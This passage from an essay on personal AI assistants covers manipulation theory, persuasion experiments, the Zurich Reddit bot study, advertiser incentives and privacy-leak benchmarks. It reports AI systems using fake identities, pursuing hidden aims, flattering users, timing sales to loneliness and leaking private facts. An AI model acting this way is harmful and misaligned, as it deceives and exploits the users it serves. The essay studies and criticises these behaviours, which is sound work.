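A label on the answer could prompt the user to ask. Gemini's "Personalizing" message shows that personal information is involved, but not what kind. A better label would list the sources the assistant had opened, such as "Calendar, Search history", and show the details only when the user tapped it. The software can compile that list from its log of tool calls instead of relying on the model's account of its reasons. The list wouldn't show which record had changed the answer. But if the user could exclude one source and ask again, they could test that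 source's effect more precisely than by switching off all personalization.

Every personalized answer should carry the same kind of label, since one that appeared only with sensitive facts would give them away.

Labels like these let the assistant disclose that searches shaped the answer without displaying the searches, which makes the choice between hiding an influence and distressing the user less stark. The user can look at the searches later, in private. They may still dislike what they find, as Monteiro and colleagues' participants often did when an inference was both intrusive and unexpected, but they will have chosen when to look, and they can correct the guess.

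Many people won't tap a label on a list of weekend plans, so the influence stays hidden from them. Some philosophers consider hidden influence a mark of manipulation, so how much silent use is acceptable should depend on what the user could lose. A user who isn't shown a wine bar misses a pleasant evening at worst. Suppose the same user asks for job openings, and the assistant leaves out every job with frequent travel because of the pregnancy searches. The user could miss a promotion because of a guess and never find out that the job existed. The assistant should show all the jobs, and if travel might matter, it can ask how much the user wants.

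## When personal data makes influence manipulative

An assistant that hides travel-heavy jobs from a user may still be trying to help, but the same kind of knowledge can also serve somebody else. Suppose an assistant has worked out from a user's records that they usually go running at six in the evening and tend to feel lonely late on Sundays. At six it sends a reminder about the run. Late on Sunday it suggests a pair of expensive headphones, and the shop pays the assistant's company for each sale. Both times, the assistant uses a pattern the user never mentioned to choose when a message is most likely to work. Most people would call the reminder helpful and the headphones manipulative, but philosophers disagree about what the difference is.

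### Hidden influence and bad reasons

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion, by contrast, openly offers reasons or incentives, while coercion leaves someone with only one acceptable option, and they know it. People who have been manipulated don't fully understand why they acted as they did, or whether it served their own ends. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and the more closely they target a particular person, the more worrying the manipulation is. But the article's definition requires only that the influence be hidden. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes the exploitation of weaknesses in its definition.

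Their example is a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person are tempting them, not manipulating them, because the person can see what the friends are doing. Friends who quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will come across them are being manipulative, even though they mean well and the person agrees that drinking is a bad idea.

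On this account, the headphones example counts as manipulation because hardly anyone would guess that the timing was based on the user's loneliness. The running reminder doesn't, because anyone can work out why it comes at six. Susser and colleagues require only that an influence not defeat the assumptions people normally rely on, not that people be told every detail of how it works. But suppose the assistant discovers that the user runs more often if the reminder arrives just after they have looked at old photos of themselves, and starts sending it then. The definition counts that reminder as manipulation even though the user wants to run.

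The usual objection is that plenty of manipulation is done openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, all of which are hard to miss. If the assistant had written, "You seem lonely tonight. These headphones might cheer you up," it would have hidden nothing. Susser and colleagues would have to say that a user who bought the headphones was moved by a bad reason, or coerced if the offer was irresistible. Neither description seems right, because the assistant would still be using the user's loneliness to make a sale.

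Other philosophers define manipulation by what it does to a person's reasoning. In the simplest version, manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. This definition is too narrow because it excludes the suggestion about headphones, which the user reads and thinks about before deciding. Counting any non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, since that would include dressing up for a job interview.

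A better version is that manipulation corrupts reasoning. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, for example by making a belief false or an emotion unsuited to the situation. Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Either account can explain why the headphones are worse than the reminder, if loneliness makes it seem that the headphones will fix something they won't.

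These accounts also handle a third case better. Suppose the assistant makes the same guess about Sunday nights but suggests a choir that is looking for members. If the assistant keeps its guess to itself both times, the hidden-influence account can't easily distinguish this suggestion from the one about headphones. These accounts can, because loneliness is a good reason to join a choir but a poor reason to buy headphones. However, they require somebody to decide what the user has reason to do, and that can be disputed. Music does comfort lonely people, so loneliness may be a better reason to buy headphones than it first appears.

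Software raises another difficulty because an assistant might learn from sales records that eleven on Sunday is a good time to sell headphones, even if nobody at the company has thought about loneliness. Susser and colleagues believe that manipulators must intend their influence to be hidden, though they also criticize "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Michael Klenk's 2022 account fits this case more directly. He argues that manipulators don't care whether their method shows people a reason to do what the manipulator wants, and a company can be careless in this way without planning to manipulate anyone.

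| Account | Reminder at the usual hour | Headphones, with no mention of loneliness | Headphones, with loneliness mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Corrupting reasoning | Not manipulative | Manipulative if loneliness makes the purchase look better than it is | The same |
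| Careless influence | Not manipulative if the aim is to help the user run | Manipulative if the company cares only whether the timing sells | The same |

Anne Barnhill has suggested that applied ethics can often skip defining manipulation and look at whichever feature prompted the complaint. That approach is sensible here, because the headphones suggestion prompts two separate complaints. The user can't see why it came when it did, and it relies on a weakness. A company could fix the first problem with a sentence of explanation, but the suggestion would still rely on the weakness.

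### How a profile can increase influence

Suppose a company wants the Saturday user to book a spa day. A general advertisement has to give a reason that appeals to most people, such as a discount. An assistant that has read the friend's message could tell the user that they deserve some kindness after a hard month, which would mean little to someone whose month had been fine.

The assistant could also adjust its tone, sounding brisk to one user and tender to another, though it's unclear how much this would influence them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality while it asked for charitable donations. The variations affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect their donations.

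Unlike a billboard, an agent that works between conversations can also time its message for when the user is having a bad evening. It can then record whether the user booked and try something different next time. Muse's instructions already include noticing which nudges work on a particular person.

A company can use what worked on earlier users to persuade a new one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much each reply will change a person's mind. They then had a chatbot draft at least 12 possible replies at every turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect.

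How much a profile adds depends on how far people differ in what persuades them. Let *p*ᵢ(*m*) be the chance that message *m* persuades person *i*. The most that tailoring can add is

average over people of [max over *m* of *p*ᵢ(*m*)] − max over *m* of [average over people of *p*ᵢ(*m*)]

In the first term, each person gets the message that works best on them, while in the second, everyone gets the message that works best on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the users respond better to kindness and half to a discount. The right message persuades 12 percent of the users who receive it, and the wrong one persuades 8 percent. Sending everyone the same message persuades 10 percent, so perfect tailoring adds two percentage points. If the assistant guesses right only three times in four, it persuades 11 percent, so tailoring adds only one point. If the discount works best on everyone,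 tailoring adds nothing, however good the profile is.

### What personal data added in experiments

The best-known experiment seemed to show a large gain in persuasiveness from personal data. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

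When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds of a participant agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 percent higher than when two people debated without it. This means that when the AI and the human were not equally persuasive, the AI was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time (1.812 / 2.812). Without the information, the odds were 21.9 percent higher with GPT-4 than with a human opponent, a difference that could have been due to chance. The same information did not detectably help human debaters.

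The headline figure compares an AI that had personal data with humans who didn't, so it mixes the effect of the data with the difference between AI and humans. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of a profile. The article originally reported a significant difference there too, but this was based on a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that personal information raised the odds by 48.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent, so the true effect could be nothing or very large.

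Hackenburg and colleagues collected far more data, from 76,977 adults in the UK across three experiments. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. When the model was trying to persuade them, the conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways: they put the participant's opinion and reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations labeled with such details and nine demographic and political facts, and used the same information to choose among candidate replies.

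On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no personalization method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence had a much larger effect, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

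An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage when GPT-4 tailored single political messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed with critics that their null result was not conclusive and said they expected other experiments to find some effect. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes such an effect in experiments by Sandra Matz and colleagues, who had ChatGPT match messages to people's psychological profiles. The matched messages were more persuasive and influenced how much people were willing to pay or donate.

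The correction removes some of the apparent conflict. Salvi and colleagues' estimate rests on 150 debates with personal information and 150 without, so it is too imprecise to rule out a small effect. The research is also hard to pool. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria, and their measures ranged from changed attitudes to how effective people thought a message was.

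How much tailoring helps probably also depends on the subject. If good evidence is what persuades people most on a political question, it may work best for nearly everyone, and tailoring would then add little. Tastes in phones or holidays differ more, so tailoring may help more there. Conversation may also reduce the advantage of having a profile, because a model without one can still learn what someone cares about from their replies.

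We can't learn much about the headphones from this research. The researchers mostly gave the models demographic facts and stated opinions, which contain much less information than ten years of email. The participants had also signed up for a study and sat down to do it, so no model could wait for a bad Sunday to approach them. The experiments suggest that knowing a person's age and politics helps an AI only a little in choosing its argument, but the researchers didn't test what an AI could do by choosing when to make it.

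### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested tailored persuasion on people who hadn't signed up for a study. For four months, their AI bots posted in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The bots wrote 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder.

Before replying, some of the bots researched the person who had started the discussion. BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors* reports that they tailored their arguments to people's Reddit histories. An AI was inferring the traits of people who didn't know that it was reading their old posts or that they were arguing with software. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that bots also invented identities, claiming to be a rape victim, a worker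 at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement.

The personalized version succeeded most often, 18 percent of the time, and users didn't notice it. But that figure doesn't show how much the profiles contributed. A good argument from someone who knew nothing about the user might have done nearly as well, and a moving story from an invented victim might have done better than both.

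The researchers eventually told the forum's moderators, who announced the experiment in late April 2025 and called it "psychological manipulation", as quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. In an email quoted by eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said the subject was so important that it was "crucial to conduct a study of this kind". The university at first stood by its approval of the study, although Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the principal investigator had received a warning. The university later said that it was investigating and that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against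 Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical".

The people in the forum had agreed to let other people try to change their minds, but that consent didn't cover software with a false biography. This objection holds even though the researchers were right that people behave differently when they know they are in a study, and that someone with worse motives could run the same bots without telling anyone.

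Most of the accounts above support the moderators' charge. The influence was hidden, and testimony from an invented rape victim is a bad reason presented as a good one. The use of profiles is harder to judge on its own. Suppose a bot had admitted to being a bot, made nothing up, and picked its best honest argument after reading someone's public posts. On Jakob Mainz's view, drawing conclusions from people's public posts would not violate their right to privacy. Someone concerned about corrupted reasoning would probably find nothing wrong with the argument either. Susser and colleagues could still object that the person didn't know why they were hearing that particular argument. The bot could meet this objection by telling the person that it had read their earlier posts before answering.

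### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

The Reddit users met each bot briefly, but people may talk to an assistant every day. One worry is that an assistant that knows its user will win their affection, which will make them easier to steer. In September 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a trial that tested part of this. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the chatbot kept nothing from earlier days. In another, it received summaries of earlier conversations, and in a third, it received a description of the person based on a long questionnaire about their personality, life and hobbies.

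People felt closer to the chatbot each day, and personal data made no detectable difference. Average closeness scores were 4.16 without personal data, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire. People did notice the personalization, since they rated both personalized chatbots as knowing them much better. Five days of attentive conversation seem to have been enough to create some attachment.

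Some of the smaller results are less reassuring. After the last session, participants had to come up with unusual uses for a household object, with suggestions from the AI. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions than the control group, though no more of its impossible ones. The number of personal details people revealed also rose faster in the memory group, even though they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. If that holds up, memory helps an assistant collect more personal information. Both effects were small, and the researchers didn't correct these exploratory tests for the number of comparisons they made.

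After the first day, people in both personalized groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than those in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that they may have found the chatbot presumptuous. But the chatbot with a memory had no stored information on the first day, so the instruction to personalize may explain the difference better than any personal fact.

The trial also tested a fairly well-behaved chatbot. In a pilot, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so the researchers instructed every version not to. A company that measures success by how long people stay might not add that instruction. The chatbot also worked only from facts people had stated, because the researchers had told it not to guess at others.

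Flattery could change the result as well. Akbulut and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 on sycophantic AI, meaning models that tell people what they want to hear. One found that these models made people less inclined to act kindly in conflicts, and the other found that using them over time left people less satisfied with human company. Memory could make flattery more effective, because the model would already have information about what the user wants to hear. If the Saturday user asked who was to blame for the separation, an assistant that had read the friend's sympathetic message could use it to give the answer the user wanted. The trial didn't vary flattery, so it can't show the combined effect of memory and flattery, which Akbulut and colleagues recommend studying.

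### When advertisers pay for the assistant

Many critics worry more about who pays for a user's profile than about what it can do. They argue that a company funded by advertising earns more when users buy more, so it has a reason to find out when each user is easiest to sell to. It can learn this from the same records that help the assistant plan a weekend, and the user can't tell whether a suggestion is meant to help them or to sell them something.

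Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 Australian newspaper report on a leaked Facebook document. According to the document, the company could detect when users as young as 14 felt "stressed", "defeated" or "worthless", moments when advertisers might want to reach them. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that it offered tools to target people this way.

Susser and colleagues also discuss Uber, which told drivers who tried to log off that they were, for example, $10 short of earning $330. They judge this pushy but not manipulative, since every driver could see that Uber was trying to keep them working. They add that it would be different if Uber secretly timed such messages to the days when a driver's bills were due. Gemini can already use information from bank accounts that users link to it, and bills arrive by email. A company with that access would already have the data it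 needed to time messages this way.

Even a small effect gives a company a strong incentive to keep looking for lonely Sundays. Defenders of advertising argue that critics exaggerate its power, and Michael Phillips collected a good deal of evidence for this in 1997. Hackenburg and colleagues also found small effects. But suppose that choosing the moment raises the share of suggestions that lead to a sale from 2.0 to 2.1 percent. Across ten million suggestions, the company would make 10,000 extra sales, though no single user would notice the difference.

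A company can also steer people without a profile of them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which chatbots with secret aims moved people toward harmful choices about money and emotional problems. Chatbots with only a secret aim did nearly as well as those that also used psychological tactics. So even without personal data, an assistant could harm its users by quietly favoring whichever shop pays the company.

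Removing advertisements wouldn't entirely remove the incentive to manipulate users, because a company that sells subscriptions profits when users feel they can't do without the assistant. Shen and colleagues include this among the hidden incentives they study. In their example, a user says they have no one to talk to, and the assistant replies that it can be "the one place you come to".

The argument from advertising is therefore strongest where sales affect the assistant's own advice. If a separate system chooses an advertisement and puts it in a labeled box, users can discount it as they do on any website. Google's October change lets information from Gmail help choose advertisements, which differs from letting advertisers help choose Gemini's answers. If a company trains the assistant or ranks its answers by whether they lead to purchases, no label can show users which parts of an answer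 are there to help them and which are there to sell.

Outsiders would have trouble detecting this kind of manipulation by reading conversations. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people discuss everyday problems with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden aim. Scores from four existing automated methods for spotting manipulative or persuasive language didn't track how far people's beliefs had moved. Outsiders would probably learn more by setting up test accounts that differ only in signs of loneliness, asking each the same questions, and counting how often the assistant suggests something that earns the company money.

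### Teachers and friends tailor too

A company could answer that adapting to people is not in itself manipulative, because anyone good at helping people does it, and most good teaching would otherwise count as manipulation. A teacher explains percentages with league tables to a pupil who loves football. A friend waits until someone has slept before bringing up their debts. Both choose the argument, the tone and the moment based on what they know about the person, and they learn from what worked last time.

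The reply answers the objection to tailoring in general, but it doesn't address the headphones example. A teacher doesn't earn a commission when the pupil gets interested in percentages. The pupil also knows the teacher, can ask why the lesson uses football, and can complain if the answer is bad. The friend may try two or three ways of raising the debts, rather than testing thousands of them on thousands of people.

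One useful check is whether the influence would still work if the user knew the reason behind it. Alan Strudler made a similar point in 2005, describing manipulation as changing someone's behavior through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. A pupil who learns why an assistant's examples are about football will carry on, but a user who learns that it mentioned headphones because people spend more when they are lonely would probably close the app.

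Well-meant tailoring can fail this check too. The friends who planted the articles about alcohol might have been ignored if they had explained themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers. The student ends up with more control over their life, and many people would forgive the teacher, but it would have been better to convince the student openly if that was possible. An assistant has less excuse than the teacher, because it can give its reason in the same message as its suggestion.

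Some bad influence, such as guilt trips, passes the check, so it also matters whether the tailoring draws attention to a reason the user really has. Suggesting the choir does this, and the assistant could say, "You've mentioned that Sundays are quiet, and this choir is looking for people," if the user had in fact mentioned it. If the assistant had worked it out from unanswered messages, an honest explanation would reveal the guess to a lonely person late on a Sunday night. It would be kinder to list the choir among other local events on Thursday, when the user asks about the weekend.

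## How well models judge which personal facts to use

An assistant that lists the choir on Thursday but leaves out the unanswered messages has judged which facts belong in its answer. A norm of appropriate use protects users only if their assistants can make that judgment. Researchers have mostly tested it in a related case, where the assistant writes to someone else on the user's behalf and could include private facts in the message.

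### Turning the norm into a score

In most of these tests, researchers invent a user profile, choose a task and a recipient, and label facts in the profile as needed for the task or out of place in it. The model writes its message, and another model or a program checks which facts the message contains. The two scores are the share of needed facts that the model included and the share of out-of-place facts that it leaked. Both are necessary because a model could avoid every leak by sharing nothing, or include every needed fact by sharing the whole profile.

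Suppose the Saturday user asks the assistant to email a restaurant to book a table for dinner with a friend. The profile has six facts: the time, the number of people, the nut allergy, the separation, the clinic appointment and the pregnancy searches. The restaurant needs the first three, and the email should leave out the other three. The assistant's email gives the time and the number of people, omits the allergy, and asks for a quiet corner, explaining that the user has just separated. It includes two of the three needed facts (67 percent) and leaks one of the three private ones (33 percent).

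The user then asks the assistant to tell a neighbor that they will be out on Saturday morning, and the message mentions the clinic. It also leaks one private fact in three, but the assistant has now leaked two of the three to somebody. Some tests use this cumulative count, since nobody can take a fact back once someone has read it. If a fact has probability *p* of slipping out in any one message, the probability that it has slipped out at least once after *n* independent messages is

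1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A risk of 1 percent per message becomes about 33 percent after 40 messages.

### Filling in forms and writing from memory

In *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024), Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research had assistants fill in online forms for invented people. The test used 51 types of personal information and 14 situations, such as opening a bank account or subscribing to a clothes shop's newsletter. Eight people judged which information each form needed.

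In the simplest design, one model filled in the form and left blank any field it considered inappropriate. Gemini Ultra correctly filled in 79 percent of the fields it should have, but it also filled in 21 percent of the fields it should have left blank. In a better design, a supervisor model described each flow of information in terms of contextual integrity and decided whether to allow it, and a second model filled in only the approved fields. The best version correctly filled in 87 percent of the needed fields and leaked information in 1 percent of the fields that should have been blank.

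Those models are now outdated, but the division of labor may still be useful, because the model that writes can't leak a field it never receives. Dividing the work this way is easier for a form, where the supervisor can check one field at a time, than for an email.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this judgment in free-form messages instead. Each of its ten invented users had about 147 remembered facts and about 46 tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. For a typical task, about 7 facts were labeled as needed and 84 as off-limits. GPT-5 assigned the labels by playing three types of people, from very private to unconcerned about privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.

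Each task was run five times, and a fact counted as leaked if it appeared in any message where it was out of place. GPT-5 leaked 25.1 percent of the facts and included 56.6 percent of the needed ones. GPT-4o leaked 14.8 percent but included only 43.9 percent of the needed ones. Qwen-3 32B, an open model, leaked 69.1 percent. In one message, a model told an emergency room about a withheld $3,500 bonus. More often, the models chose the right subject but the wrong details. For example, GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts it needed, along with some it didn't need.

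These scores are also out of date, but the finding that leaks accumulated is more lasting. When GPT-5 ran each task only once, the share of facts it had leaked rose from 0.1 percent after one task to 9.6 percent after 40.

### Agents that read several apps

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, June 2026) tested 15 agents in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Each of the 117 scenarios included some items the agent had to share and others it had to withhold. On average, the agents leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9 percent of scenarios, and 12 of the 15 did so in more than half of them.

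Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at protecting personal information. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 96.6 percent of the tasks and leaked information in 98.3 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 81.2 percent and leaked in 13.7 percent. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8 percent, partly because it refused 41.9 percent of the scenarios. It leaked in 32.4 percent of those it attempted. *CI-Work*, a test of workplace agents, also found that better task performance often came with more privacy violations.

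Some labels are debatable. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check their to-do list and send Nora a status update with "the remaining". Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12 items, including ones about the plumber, the vet and the dry cleaner. The test counts this as a leak, and Nora probably didn't need to know about the vet. But the request was vague enough that a hurried human assistant might have done the same.

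*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), the newest comparison of agents, tested them on 936 tasks across 11 apps. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5 percent of tasks when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and in 43.6 percent when it ran in OpenClaw, another agent program. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9 or 45.0 percent, depending on the program, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4 percent. Knowing which model an agent uses is therefore not enough for a user to judge how likely it is to leak.

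Agents protected facts that look like secrets much better than other personal facts. On average, they leaked 17.1 percent of credit card details, compared with 76.5 percent of booking details and 84.7 percent of personal preferences. This difference is partly sensible, because a stranger can do more harm with a card number than with a food preference. But an old restaurant booking may reveal who the user used to have dinner with.

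These percentages are better for comparing agents with one another. None of them estimates how often agents leak in everyday use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that made other models leak, and *AgentCIScope* contains only tasks on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested commercial products instead. In June and July 2026, the researchers had fictional users talk to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. All five products could still reveal some personal facts after the researchers deleted everything. The memories visible to users also contained about 20 percent less information than the products had stored. A user who checks the memory page before asking an assistant to write to someone may therefore miss some of the facts the assistant could use.

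### Hints that give a fact away

An assistant that emails a restaurant to ask for fully cooked food, pasteurized cheese and alcohol-free drinks can reveal that the user is pregnant without saying so. In October, *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured such leaks. The researchers gave assistants routine requests about travel, meals and meetings, with or without records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as pregnancy, diabetes or debt. Another model read only the reply and made three guesses about the user. The researchers subtracted that model's success rate without the records from its success rate with them, so that lucky guesses wouldn't count as leaks.

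The table gives the results when the assistant was instructed not to overshare. Each leak rate is the share of cases in which at least one of five replies revealed the fact.

| Model | Reply names the fact | Recipient can guess the fact | Reply meets all the task's needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% | 91.2% |
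| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% | 96.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% | 94.8% |

These are some of the newest models in any of the tests, and three of them almost never state the fact. *CIMemories* would have given them nearly perfect privacy scores, because its judge counts only facts that a message states in full. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason didn't reliably reduce the hints. Removing the name of the condition from the records didn't either, because a list of insulin supplies is enough to reveal it.

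An assistant can sometimes meet a medical need without revealing the condition behind it. For a user with diabetes, Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the hotel room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication. If a useful request would still reveal the condition, they want the assistant to explain the risk and get the user's approval before sending it. This seems right, because some people wouldn't mind a hotel guessing their diagnosis if it meant getting a refrigerator.

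### Instructions, checks and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful, but the wording matters. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 stricter privacy instructions, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. Goel and Gurevych got better results by instructing agents to name the recipient, and the norms that apply to that recipient, before writing. Across three agents, leaks in attempted scenarios fell from 51.7 to 16.2 percent on average, and task completion rose from 63.2 to 86.3 percent. This instruction may work better because it gives the model a specific question to answer, whereas a general instruction to protect privacy mostly tells it to share less.

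In another test, a separate filter removed private items from finished messages. This reduced leaks, but task completion fell from 63.3 to 22.5 percent because the filter had no information about what the task required.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes two methods, one used when the model answers and the other in training. The first, PrivacyChecker, has the model list each flow of information in a planned message and decide, with a reason, whether to allow it before writing the message. On the older PrivacyLens test, it cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1 to 8.3 percent. In a harder version where OpenAI's o3 used three live tools, the leak rate fell only from 28.6 to 16.7 percent.

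For the second method, the researchers first had models reason about which facts the task needed. This reduced leaks in most models but could make them too cautious. Mistral 7B's leaks fell from 47.9 to 28.8 percent, but its helpfulness also fell, from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They rewarded completing the task with appropriate facts and penalized leaks. Mistral's helpfulness recovered to 1.84, while its leaks rose only slightly, to 31.1 percent. Llama 3.1 8B's helpfulness rose slightly, from 1.05 to 1.18, but it leaked about as much as before the training, 18.5 percent against 18.2. All the models in Microsoft's results are now old, and the trained ones were small.

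*It Takes Two* (2026) reports better results from a newer training method. After 48 tasks from *CIMemories*, a small model trained this way had leaked less than 5 percent of the facts, compared with about 21 percent for Microsoft's method and 26 percent for the untrained model. But later training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it include private memories where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that changes its assistant's manner would therefore need to test again whether it reveals private facts inappropriately.

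Developers also publish general guidance for their models. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, before the revision of October 2026, OpenAI told models not to give out private or sensitive information about people even if it was available online, and added that what counts as private depends partly on context. In its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values that Claude should weigh. It also tells Claude not to help businesses that build on the model collect their users' data illegally. This guidance is general, so the model must still decide, for example, whether a restaurant needs to know about a user's allergy. The experiments with prompts suggest that models make that decision better when given a more specific question.

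### Predicting what a user would allow

Another approach is to learn what each user wants. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a travel booking service or a bank. For each type of data, they could choose to share it always, only this time, not this time or never. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

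Participants chose "always share" for 55.6 percent of requests about entertainment but only 22.2 percent of those about finance. Within travel, they chose it for 50.8 percent of requests from a weather tool and 17.8 percent of those from a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans. People who had named travel as a privacy concern chose it less often for travel requests. Overall, older participants chose it less often, and people who knew and used AI more chose it more often. Men and women hardly differed.

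People became warier when the assistant mistakenly requested data it didn't need. The share of participants who used "never share" at least once rose from 68.0 percent on ordinary questions to 78.8 percent on those with unnecessary requests, even though there were fewer of the latter. But participants often wrongly believed that the task needed the data, and in those cases they agreed to share it about 78 percent of the time. Even when they recognized that it was unnecessary, they agreed about 38 percent of the time. No participant made the appropriate choice every time, and some choices were too cautious. Participants withheld Social Security numbers in 46.3 percent of the cases that required them.

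Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict these choices. It gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, some facts about the person, such as age and trust in AI, and predictions based on people who had made similar choices. The system's predictions were right 85.1 percent of the time, rising to 94.4 percent on the 25.9 percent of requests where it was most confident.

Participants allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data, so a program that always answered "share" would have been right 69.3 percent of the time. With no record of a person's earlier choices, the system was slightly less accurate, at 66.9 percent. Adding the person's choices from one to four earlier questions raised its accuracy to 77.7 percent. The full system still allowed 15.2 percent of the requests that people had refused. It was only 59.1 percent accurate for payment details, where a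 mistake could be expensive.

The researchers also left out every answer that applied only to one occasion, so the system never had to predict the choices of people who wanted the assistant to ask again. Even a system that predicted perfectly would repeat users' mistakes, such as sharing unnecessary data out of habit. The system looks most useful for routine requests, with the assistant asking the user about the rest, as Wu and colleagues suggest.

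### Where the tests fall short

Researchers can't easily publish real people's medical and financial records, so most of these tests use invented profiles, which are tidier than real data such as a mailbox. In *CIMemories*, every fact is a clear statement about the user, but a real assistant also sees searches the user made for a sister and tickets the user bought for a brother. A model that does well on invented profiles may still pass on something false when it works with real data.

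People also disagree about the labels. In the form-filling study, the eight raters reached no clear answer on nearly a third of the combinations of form and information, although legal rules later settled some of them. *CIMemories* and *AgentCIScope* had models play people with different attitudes and kept only the cases on which these simulated people agreed. This is a reasonable way to catch plain mistakes, but it removes the cases that people argue about. Such a test would probably exclude the example of an assistant dropping wine bars because of the pregnancy searches.

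The biggest gap is that these tests count leaks to other people. If the user asks about Saturday and the answer opens with "since you may be pregnant", it reveals nothing to anyone else, so a model could write it and still score perfectly on every test here. The over-personalization scores from Jiang and colleagues cover answers to the user, but they mostly penalize what an answer says, so they would miss one that silently leaves something out.

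Testers could check whether pregnancy searches in a user's records affect an assistant's suggestions by adapting Huang and colleagues' comparison and counting how often wine bars appear with and without those searches. Someone would still have to decide whether a difference was helpful or intrusive, and two users with the same records might disagree.

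## What data protection, competition and consumer law require

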